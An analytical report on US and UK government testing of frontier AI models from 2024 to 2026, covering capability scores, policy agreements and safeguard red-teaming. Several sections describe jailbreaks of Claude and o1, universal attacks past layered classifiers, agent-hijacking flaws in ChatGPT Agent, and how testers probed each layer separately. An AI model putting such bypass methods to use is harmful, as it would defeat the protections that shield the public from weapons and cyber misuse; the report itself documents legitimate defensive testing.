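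The safeguard results were much clearer. The UK institute attacked the upgraded model with the same jailbreak it had developed against the June version. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the model complied with 77.8 per cent of requests on a single attempt and with 97.8 per cent at least once in five attempts. The jailbroken model remained about as capable, scoring 60.1 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 60.6 per cent without the attack. A simple template aimed at models acting as agents raised compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. The US institute, using variants of public jailbreaks, also got the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested.

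In its commentary *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, saw significant shortcomings in both the biology and the safeguard results. The safeguard results support this reading, although the institutes pointed out that earlier research had found the same vulnerability in other public models. The biology results support it less well, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences may be of little help to someone working in a laboratory. The institutes recommended experiments with human participants to test this.

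The evaluators called the findings preliminary and warned against reading them as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tried only simple agent designs and spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the scores probably understated the model's abilities. They also expected ordinary users, who would have much more time, to find better techniques and more thorough jailbreaks.

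### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude report appeared, the US institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in expertise from the rest of the government. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the participating departments and agencies: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The US institute chaired the taskforce and expected more agencies to join.

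The taskforce was to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, according to Government Technology. MeriTalk reported that members would contribute specialists, equipment and other resources. The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) sent researchers. PNNL (2024) traced the approach to President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI.

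The taskforce addressed the US institute's limited access to specialists in network attacks and pathogens. Its announced members all came from government, so it did not give officials and companies a way to make decisions together. Its announced tasks did not include approving model releases.

### The test of o1

OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not publish a safeguard evaluation. The version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so jailbreaking it would have revealed little about the final product.

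The evaluators again had access for a limited time. They spent part of it rewriting prompts and adding ways to recover from errors, because the early version of o1 had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. These problems may still have affected the results. On a set of UK tasks that required a model to notice when a tool was faulty, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for the older o1-preview.

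o1 did best in the US cyber test. It solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts, while the best comparison models solved 14. The error bars overlap, but they mainly reflect the selection of challenges, and all the models attempted the same ones. o1 looks stronger when the models are compared challenge by challenge, because it solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others did, one of them in all ten attempts. However, no model in the two reports, including o1, solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

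Specialists from the NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reviewed the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models could do in practice. Both agencies had experts on the new taskforce, but the evaluators did not say whether the taskforce conducted the review.

The UK cyber results were less favourable. OpenAI's o1 solved 79 per cent of the easier tasks, compared with 90 per cent for the upgraded Sonnet. The report's figures for the apprentice level are inconsistent. The summary lists 46 per cent for o1, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results list 36 per cent.

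In biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five LAB-Bench categories and about level with them on the fifth, tables. When evaluators took the answer it gave most often in 20 attempts, it matched the experts on cloning procedures, though there were only 33 questions. The US institute also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had helped the models. Some wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the correct length was 379. The UK institute again withheld its biology results.

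The table gives the main scores in per cent, with one standard error where the institutes published it. "Best other" is the strongest comparison model in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5 | 35 | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 35.0 ± 7.6 |
| US cyber, average for a single attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 34.5 ± 7.1 | 29.8 ± 6.9 |
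| UK cyber, technical non-expert level | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | 36 | 29 | 36 or 46 | 46 |
| US machine-learning engineering | 57.3 ± 7.3 | 46.2 ± 5.3 | 47.7 ± 4.0 | 48.7 ± 6.9 |
| UK software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The scores in the Claude and o1 columns are not directly comparable because the institutes changed their methods between the tests. The effect is visible in the scores of the upgraded Sonnet, which was the subject of the first test and a comparison model in the second. Its machine-learning average fell from 57.3 per cent to 48.6 per cent in the o1 report. The o1 table omits one of the original nine tasks, but this does not explain the drop, since Sonnet's earlier average on the other eight was about 58. The evaluators had also changed the limits on each attempt and raised the number of attempts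 from five to ten. The drop of nearly nine points is larger than many of the differences between models in the table.

The UK institute said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities. This is a serious limitation because the upper limit matters most in a test for dangerous abilities.

These scores show what two governments could measure in late 2024, but they are no guide to the risks of newer models. Epoch AI's database page *o1* ranks o1 first of 86 models at the time of its release and 117th of 240 on the current list, where the upgraded Sonnet is 149th.

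### What the tests changed

In both cases the institutes gave the developer their initial findings before the model's release but did not publish their reports before then. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared on 19 November, four weeks after the model. The o1 report is dated December 2024. Both it and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the model's release date as 5 December, so the report came out no earlier than the model.

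The institutes could have released their conclusion about Claude on 22 October without giving attackers any more help, because the findings they eventually published identified the jailbreaks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". There are reasons to wait, since a company needs time to respond and details of a working jailbreak could help attackers. But the delay meant that businesses adopted the model for four weeks without knowing that two governments had found its safeguards easy to defeat.

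Neither the Claude report nor the o1 report recommended for or against release, and both warned against treating their results as a verdict on safety. This was partly scientific caution, since the tests covered a few domains and left out much of what determines real-world risk. It also meant that neither company had to explain why it had released its model.

The companies applied rules that they had written themselves and could change, though these rules could stop a release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* describes the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts, and its safety evaluations as following the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2024) stated in the o1 system card, its safety report on the model, that it could deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place.

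No published evidence shows that the tests changed either model. Neither NIST's summary of the Claude test nor the full o1 report mentions any modification made in response to the findings. OpenAI added protections to o1 after the institutes had received their version, but it had already planned them, so they are not evidence of the tests' influence. For Claude, NIST referred specifically to "the version of the safeguards" that the institutes had tested. Anthropic may have strengthened them before release or left them unchanged.

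The clearest effect was on the evaluators' methods. Between the two reports, the US institute added free-response biology questions and brought in security specialists to read transcripts. These changes were useful for later tests but did not affect who controlled a release.

### Where the agreements stand on the levels of decision power

The published evidence suggests that the US institute's role under the memoranda reached the level of advice. It received unreleased models, told the developers what it had found, and had announced that it would suggest safety improvements. Whether it made specific recommendations about Claude or o1 is not public. The executive order's reporting duty was at the lowest level, receiving information, but it was the only part of the arrangement that a company could not lawfully refuse.

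Nothing in NIST's announcement or the two reports suggests that the government could delay a release, set conditions on it or forbid it. The unpublished memoranda could contain a minimum testing period, but if they were as non-binding as Jackson described, a company could ignore it without legal consequences. Officials may also have asked privately for more time or a particular fix, and a company may have agreed, but such requests would still count as advice.

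The two cases are also weak evidence of how the government would have responded to a dangerous model. Neither model performed far above its competitors, and both struggled with tasks that a junior security professional could do. An official with the power to forbid their release might well have allowed it. The safeguard findings on Claude were the most likely grounds for a dispute, but weak safeguards are less alarming on a model with modest capabilities.

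The UK institute could have tested whether those findings made any difference simply by repeating its pre-release jailbreak on the public version of the upgraded Sonnet and comparing the scores. The institutes did use the model again a few weeks later, as a comparison for o1, but they published results only on its capabilities.

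## Joint testing of safeguards in 2025

No published evidence shows that the 2024 tests changed either model, but the evidence for 2025 is much better. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described weaknesses that government testers had found in their safeguards, and how they had responded. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the filters around its Claude models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers the model GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, dates the company posts to 6 October, but both are dated 12 September.

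The testing took place under the companies' existing voluntary agreements with the two institutes. By August, OpenAI had signed an updated agreement with the US centre, covering evaluations before and after release.

### Safeguards in layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse such requests. A fast classifier also checked whether a conversation concerned biology, and if it did, a reasoning model judged whether the answer was safe to show. Automated systems and human reviewers looked for users who kept asking and banned them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the material it should have caught.

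Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do a similar job. These language models check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both companies worried most about universal jailbreaks. They expected an amateur to need weeks or months of guidance to build a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would be of little use.

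Layered safeguards make a product harder to attack, but also slower to test from outside. Suppose a new attack has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three independent layers. Only one attack in a thousand will get past all three, and an outsider whose attempt fails may not learn which layer stopped it. A tester who can attack each layer separately needs about ten attempts per layer, or thirty in total, and can then try to combine the successful attacks. These figures are invented and real layers are not independent, but needing fewer attempts is the main argument for giving testers access to the parts of a system as well as the whole.

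### Access over several months

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers safeguard prototypes, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the monitoring models' reasoning, which helped them see why a monitor had let something through. During the tests, OpenAI switched off some protections and the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

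The work went in rounds, in which the institute attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on the testers' findings.

Anthropic's arrangement with both institutes was similar. It began as consultation and grew over about a year into ongoing access at various stages of development. The testers received several versions of the classifiers, including some not yet in use, and models with protection ranging from none to full. Anthropic gave them descriptions of how the safeguards fitted together, a record of known weaknesses, and detailed rules on what the classifiers should block. Testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. During critical phases, the company was in daily contact with them.

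In 2025, the testers could retest a safeguard after the company had repaired it, which the brief tests of 2024 had not allowed. OpenAI said it had deliberately not tied the UK work to a single launch, and that ongoing collaboration could yield more than a one-off test before release.

METR, a research non-profit, spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 for risks from autonomy. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, METR noted that the evaluation came so late that, if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act on it would already have passed.

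### What the testers found

The US centre, then called CAISI, studied whether an attacker could take over an agent that someone else was using. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff understand how the system worked, and they attacked the product again after its release. They found two previously unknown flaws. In certain circumstances, these would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

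At first the centre's staff thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they then developed a combined attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. Its account implies that the centre found the flaws after the product's public release. If so, early access helped only indirectly, by teaching the testers where to look.

The UK institute began testing biological safeguards on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds, government testers found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven and would send the updated system back for more testing. The product therefore apparently came out before the institutes had finished checking the fixes.

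By September the UK institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, a count that may include the seven attacks. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected the way it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also fixed configuration errors that had let harmful material bypass moderation.

UK testers found several ways past GPT-5's trained refusals that did not make its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor caught the resulting material in all but one case, where the attack got past every layer. That problem was still unresolved when OpenAI released the model on 7 August, and OpenAI wrote in the accompanying system card that the attack "is being patched".

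OpenAI's other outside testers had not found an equally effective attack. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours on GPT-5 without finding one that avoided every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK testers had internal documents and accounts that could not be banned, so these results are not a fair comparison of skill. They are reasonable evidence that government experts with deep access found something the company's other tests had missed.

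Anthropic published fewer details, giving no total number of weaknesses and no repair times. It described five kinds of finding, some from before deployment and some from after. It patched several weaknesses and improved its detection of others. In response to one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking the single attack. In September it was still using another jailbreak, produced by the testers' automated tools, to improve its defences.

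| Work | Reported findings | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| US centre on ChatGPT Agent's security | Two flaws; a combined attack worked about half the time | Fixed within one business day |
| Government testing of biological safeguards before ChatGPT Agent's release | Seven universal attacks in four rounds | All patched, with further testing to follow |
| UK institute on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, May to August | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to products, enforcement and classifiers |
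| UK institute on GPT-5 | One attack past every layer | Repair under way at release |
| Both institutes on Anthropic's classifiers | Five kinds of finding, no total | Patches, better detection and one redesign |

Redesigning safeguards can take longer than the quick repair to ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic estimated in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that new defence techniques or architecture changes would take weeks to months. It did not publish how long it spent on the redesign that the institutes prompted.

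According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), a tester without early access misses the period when a company can still change safeguards before launch. Companies can also repair models on their own servers after launch, as OpenAI did. Early access matters most for weaknesses that take months to correct, because users would otherwise have access to the product while the company fixes it.

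### Whether the safeguards became stronger

OpenAI reported the UK institute's opinion that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger, which a count of repaired weaknesses would not show. Towards the end of the testing, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many alerts while developing it. An ordinary user who set off as many alerts would probably have lost their account.

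AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal attack on the earlier system's biological safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute estimated that this was about forty times the effort.

This comparison covers only two systems, and the institute named neither. It attributed progress in the field to better safety training and real-time monitoring as well as to more work on finding and repairing jailbreaks, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of the joint testing from that of the companies' other work. The later attack also worked about as well as the earlier one once the expert had found it. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

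### Which claims both sides confirm

Most of the detail comes from the companies, but the institutes confirmed the outline in two short statements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations as voluntary and confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. It does not give the findings, which are in the companies' posts.

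NIST, the US centre's parent agency, confirms in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that the centre identified security issues with both companies. It also endorses the companies' descriptions of "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations".

The institutes and the companies agree that the institutes had unusual access and found weaknesses, and that the companies improved their products as a result. Neither institute's statement confirms the number of vulnerability reports, the success rate of the attack on ChatGPT Agent, the one-day repair or Anthropic's redesign. The institutes referred readers to the company posts, which implies that they had no serious objection to them, but this is weaker confirmation than publishing their own results.

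The agreement is also between parties that all benefit from presenting the work as a success. The companies improve their reputations, and the institutes show that they are useful. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that some experts doubted whether the two governments still cared much about AI safety.

Some of the companies' claims are more credible because they are unflattering. OpenAI had little to gain from disclosing that it had released GPT-5 while still repairing a weakness that defeated every layer of its safeguards, and Anthropic did not have to reveal that one attack had made it rebuild its defences. The press coverage does not independently verify the claims. CyberScoop worked from the company posts and appears to have misread them in places. It reported that OpenAI's engineers had first thought the agent flaws harmless, but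 OpenAI had attributed that view to the US centre. It also listed training data among what the companies had shared, although neither company's post mentions any.

### Advice as a form of influence

The institutes had an advisory role, and their advice had more visible effect than in 2024. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to their findings, though officials had no authority to order it. The companies might have found some of the weaknesses anyway. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards totaled more than 5,000 hours, and Anthropic was offering outsiders up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attack that got past all of GPT-5's protections is the best evidence that the institutes' work added to this other testing.

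A company that already pays outsiders to report jailbreaks is likely to welcome the same reports from a government. Fixing the vulnerabilities took engineering time, but the published accounts do not suggest that an institute asked a company to delay a release or remove a profitable feature. The collaborations are therefore weak evidence of what happens when advice is expensive to follow, or when officials and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, as they did over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

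The companies also decided what the institutes could examine. OpenAI supplied the specific queries for the government tests of its biological safeguards, and its own policies defined what counted as misuse. Testers who use a company's definition can establish whether the safeguards enforce its policy, but not whether the policy forbids the right things. AISI reported that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse. It attributed the differences between systems mostly to how much effort companies had made and which products they had chosen to give their best defences.

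The release decisions also rested on company standards, and each company judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient, though the institutes' findings could inform that judgement. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that ChatGPT Agent's safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic's written standard required safeguards to be robust against persistent misuse, and the company acknowledged that this requirement had several reasonable interpretations. It chose one that required significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, rejected stricter ones as disproportionate, and concluded that it had met the standard.

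OpenAI released GPT-5 knowing of an attack that defeated every layer of its safeguards. It argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account. That is a reasonable defence, and there is no public evidence that the UK institute objected or wanted a delay. But no published rule required OpenAI to finish the repair before release, or to get the institute's agreement to release the model without it.

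Anthropic gave the institutes a list of its known weaknesses. A company might be slower to share such a list with testers who could use it to block a launch, which is an argument for not giving them that power. The drawback of relying on voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it just when its next model is most worth testing.

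## The renegotiated US agreements with five developers

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, CAISI, and a new mission for the US AI Safety Institute. The centre tested ChatGPT Agent under that name and mission the same summer. By May 2026 it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new mission and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

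### The change of mission in June 2025

In 2024 NIST said the institute's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI systems. Lutnick gave the centre a more commercial role. The Commerce Department said it would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research, help companies develop voluntary standards, and assess how American AI compared with that of foreign competitors.

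Lutnick also gave the centre a new task, unusual for a measurement agency, of representing US interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The officials who test American models must therefore also protect the companies that make them from foreign rules. This gives them a reason to withhold bad results, since a foreign regulator could cite them.

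Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), of the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to hold AI to national security standards while freeing innovators from them. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's item for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead presented the view that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name.

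The centre's work in the following months supports the second reading, since it attacked ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's classifiers much as the old institute might have done. But its list of risks had narrowed. Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", and an official who read that phrase strictly could drop the tests of AI development given to Claude and o1 in 2024, because the danger they address is still mostly predicted.

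### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, presented testing American models partly as a way to learn what the government will have to defend against, which has little to do with restraining their developers. According to the plan, American companies lead in AI, so the risks in their models are likely to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

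The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies would contribute their knowledge of cyber-attacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems, a task Lutnick had already given it, and keep its tests current with help from national security agencies and research institutions.

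Under a separate part of the plan, on evaluations in general, CAISI was to help write guidelines for federal agencies that test AI for their own use, and to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. The White House also wanted regulators, over time, to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. For example, a banking regulator might ask for test results before it accepts a bank's use of a model. That would affect the bank's use of the model but would not give CAISI any say over its release.

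The law firm Steptoe pointed out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations, although its findings could prompt other bodies to do so. Steptoe also quoted the plan's instruction that CAISI, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, checking them for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan's recommendations on testing American frontier models do not mention publication.

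Those recommendations also do not cover developers that refuse to take part. In November, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed that the White House science office work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing for dangerous capabilities, in case voluntary arrangements proved inadequate (CNAS, 2025).

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said they built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* identified them as the same three companies, but MeriTalk identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements dated from August 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft,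 and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* also reported that those two had renegotiated. OpenAI had signed an updated agreement by August 2025, so it probably renegotiated long before the announcement.

NIST summarised the terms without reproducing the agreements. Its wording leaves the companies a good deal of freedom:

- **Testing before and after release.** The agreements "enable" the government to evaluate models before the public can use them and to assess them afterwards. NIST did not write that companies must submit every model, or any particular one. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* turned this option into an accomplished fact in its headline.
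- **Reduced safeguards.** NIST's word "frequently", for how often developers supply models in this state, leaves open whether the agreements oblige them to do so.
- **Classified settings.** In a classified environment, evaluators could compare a model's answers with secret information about real weapons, which they could not safely send to a company's servers.
- **Other agencies.** Their evaluators may join the tests, with the TRAINS Taskforce as the channel for feedback.
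- **Information sharing and product changes.** NIST expected the agreements to support information sharing and lead to "voluntary product improvements". It did not specify what each side must share.

The agreements provide for classified testing, but Lutnick had put the centre in charge of *unclassified* evaluations. Another agency could lead the classified work while the centre handles relations with the company, but NIST did not explain how the work would be divided. Secrecy could also weaken the feedback. If evaluators find a weakness by using classified knowledge, they may be unable to tell the company's engineers exactly what the model got right, and the engineers would have to fix the fault without knowing all its details.

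NIST also said that the agreements were flexible enough to allow a quick response to advances in AI. Evaluators can presumably add a new kind of test without negotiating a new contract. But flexible terms also make it easier for a company to argue that a request goes beyond what it agreed to.

Only Microsoft's own post adds much detail about an individual agreement. Microsoft expected the work to cover its safeguards as well as its models, and to address "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security. That aim is broader than NIST's, but the post also covered Microsoft's agreement with the UK institute, so the broader wording may partly reflect British interests.

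Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a website section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST had also sent out the announcement as a bulletin, but the removal left the public with less official information about agreements whose full terms had never been available.

### More than 40 evaluations and few reports

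NIST counted more than 40 evaluations. The first known one, of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took place in the autumn of 2024, so the centre had averaged roughly two a month since then. The figure is hard to interpret further because NIST did not say how many of the models were still unreleased, which companies had made them, or whether it counted several evaluations of one model separately. A two-day check of a single skill and a month of testing across several fields could each count as one evaluation.

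The centre has published full reports on very few of these. The only known reports on American models tested before release are the two from 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which make up less than 5 per cent of the total. The centre itself published only a short statement on its 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

It has published much more about Chinese models:

| Model and developer | What the centre published |
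|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, 2025 | They lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | It trailed the leading American models by about eight months |
| GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, 2026 | An assessment of capabilities, security and safeguards |
| Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, July 2026 | A preliminary assessment of cyber capabilities, made jointly with the UK institute |

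The DeepSeek findings come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2 gives an idea of how much CAISI can disclose when it chooses to. In it, CAISI describes its benchmarks, its test set-up and its use of item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty.

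*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes closest of these to a pre-deployment test. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, but the institutes described the release of its weights, planned by 27 July, as still to come. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. The joint report appeared after the administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

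There are defensible reasons for this imbalance. Anyone can test a model that is already available, while a report on an unreleased one could reveal a company's plans. A company might also refuse to hand over its next model if it expected the results to become public. These reasons are weaker once a model is on sale and its developer has fixed the faults. The centre could then publish at least the scores, as it did in 2024. The public can currently read the centre's detailed criticisms of Chinese models but not its findings on most American models, which far more American companies and agencies are likely to use.

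### The 2024 and 2026 announcements compared

NIST wrote both announcements, which are similar in length and form. The differences below therefore reflect what the agency chose to tell the public, and the unpublished agreements may differ more or less than the announcements do.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Understand national security implications and international competition |
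| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, with earlier agreements renegotiated |
| Models covered | "Major new models" | Frontier models, with no threshold |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release |
| Risks | A range of risk areas | Risks related to national security |
| Safeguards | No mention of removing them for tests | Often reduced or removed |
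| Secrecy | No mention of classified testing | Classified testing possible |
| Partners in testing or feedback | The UK institute | Other US agencies, through the TRAINS Taskforce |
| Response to findings | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Voluntary product improvements |
| Publication of results | No commitment | No commitment |

The clearest change is in the agreements' purpose. The 2024 announcement had the word "safety" in its title, but the word does not appear in the text of the 2026 announcement. In practice, this may matter less for tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, since those tests are the same for either purpose. It matters more for risks that have no obvious connection with an enemy, such as a model giving harmful advice to a distressed user.

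Some of the other changes probably record existing practice. The evaluators of o1 had already worked with a version that lacked some protections, and NSA specialists had read the transcripts. The 2026 text does not mention the UK institute, but the two institutes still tested Kimi K3 together two months later.

The new provision for classified work is less likely to be just a change of wording. It could give evaluators better tests, but it also makes publication less likely, because officials would have to declassify a finding before releasing it. Neither announcement promised public reports, though the institutes published two in 2024.

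### Meta and the option to decline

Meta did not take part, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major US frontier laboratory now did. On 23 June, Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the administration had emailed Meta, pressing it to submit its models for voluntary review. The report described Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta had released its Muse Spark model in April.

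A Meta spokesman said the company was still working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web (2026) noted that Meta was conspicuously absent from an arrangement its rivals had accepted. No signed agreement has since been announced. At the White House on 4 August, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others agreed to a separate voluntary framework for government review (Fortune, 2026), but this is not evidence that Meta also signed with the centre.

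The emails to Meta show that the government could ask repeatedly but had to wait for an answer. Its position is similar with a developer that has already signed. Suppose Arden, the hypothetical developer, has an agreement on the 2026 terms and decides not to submit its next model. NIST mentioned no penalty for this and no duty to give notice or explain. The centre could still test the model once it was public, as it tests DeepSeek's, but it would miss the chance to warn Arden before release. It would probably also have to test the model with the safeguards on. Because NIST did not name the models in its total of 40, outsiders might never notice that one was missing.

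Arden would still have to consider its federal customers. NIST lists a memorandum between the centre and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A developer that avoids the centre before release could therefore face the same testers when it tries to sell to federal agencies. Arden might also fear that refusing would encourage compulsory testing. The day before NIST's announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering an executive order to make review mandatory, although the order President Trump signed on 2 June made it voluntary.

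### Decision power under the 2026 terms

The renegotiated agreements leave the centre at the first two levels, receiving information and advising. It can now receive information from five developers instead of two, and can test their models in classified settings. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the centre can delay, set conditions on or forbid a release.

Other parts of the government can put far more pressure on a developer than the centre can. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also set out a plan to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Anthropic nevertheless had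 a renegotiated agreement with the centre, under which it could give the centre early access to its models during the litigation.

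## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's newest model offline, despite the company's agreement with the US centre. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

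### One model in two versions

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes that restricted release as a collaboration with the US government.

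Fable 5's classifiers kept the public from using cyber abilities far beyond those of Opus 4.8. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4 per cent) and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone who fully bypassed the classifiers would have Mythos 5's abilities instead of Opus 4.8's. In another cyber test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

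### What government testers had found before the launch

The UK institute tested both versions. It received early versions of Mythos 5 and found its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected organisations in April. Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts but failed on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had gained entry.

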